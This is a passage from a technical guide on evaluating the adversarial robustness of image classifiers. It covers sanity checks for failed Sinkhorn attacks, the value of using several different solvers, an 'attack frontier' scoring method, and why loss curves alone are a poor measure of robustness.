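The radius check can miss a failed attack. On the Sinkhorn-trained MNIST network, projected Sinkhorn with less smoothing gave 82.7% accuracy at a radius of 0.3 and 90.5% at 0.5. Robust accuracy cannot rise with the radius, so the check exposes this failure. With the 2019 smoothing, accuracy fell steadily from 95.0% at 0.1 to 86.5% at 0.5, as it might for a working attack, even though the network had almost no robustness.

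### Why different solvers help

Attacks can succeed equally often and still find different kinds of changes. In a 2023 workshop paper, Liang and colleagues compared the changes using the ratio ‖δ‖₁/‖δ‖₂, which is 1 when a single value changes and √n when n values change equally. They attacked an ordinarily trained network on 500 ImageNet-100 images, and every method could fool it. Under the same distance and loss, the ratios varied more for their general solver, PyGRANSO, than for Auto-PGD.

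One explanation for why different solvers find different errors is that the usual budgets are much larger than the smallest change that causes an error. The ball then contains many separate regions of errors, and different solvers end up in different ones. A defence trained against one solver may resist the changes that solver produces and still fail against others, so testing with several solvers is more reliable than restarting one many times.

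Scionis and colleagues extended this idea in 2026, although only for Lp norms. They run several attacks that search for the smallest adversarial change and keep the smallest distance found for each image. These distances give the model's accuracy at every budget, a curve they call the attack frontier. They score each attack by comparing the area under its accuracy curve with the area under the frontier.

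For example, suppose the frontier falls in a straight line from 100% at a budget of 0 to 0% at a budget of 1. Over that range, the area under the curve is 0.5 for the frontier and 0.583 for an attack that always needs 20% more budget. The attack's score is (1 − 0.583)/(1 − 0.5), or 83%.

The full curve also matters for ranking defences, because their order can change with the perturbation budget. When Scionis and colleagues varied the L2 budget on CIFAR-10, 17 of 20 defences moved by at least five places in the ranking. Under L-infinity on ImageNet, all ten defences moved by at least two places.

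The same method could work for other distances, but the score only compares an attack with the others in the pool. If every attack used projected Sinkhorn, they could all score close to 100% while missing most of the errors in the ball. The pool needs at least one attack that enforces the budget differently.

### Recording the attack's path

Logging the loss and the distance before and after each projection can help locate a fault in a custom projection. If the loss rises at every gradient step and falls back at every projection, the projection is cancelling the attack's progress.

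A loss curve alone is a poor measure of robustness. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) recorded 20-step L-infinity PGD attacks on small Fashion-MNIST networks. Two networks adversarially trained with budgets of 0.1 and 0.2 had similar average losses after the last step (0.388 and 0.440, respectively), but their adversarial accuracies were 8.4% and 68.2%.

However, the losses came from attacks with a budget of 0.1 and the accuracies from attacks at 0.2. At 0.1, the two networks' accuracies were also similar, at 73.0% and 75.3%. The experiment therefore shows that a loss curve at one budget can't replace a test at another, but not that networks with similar loss curves can differ greatly in robustness at the same budget.

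Durgule found that the number of steps before the first error separated the networks more clearly than the loss did. This count also helps check a projection, because errors still appearing in the last few iterations suggest that the attack needs more steps.
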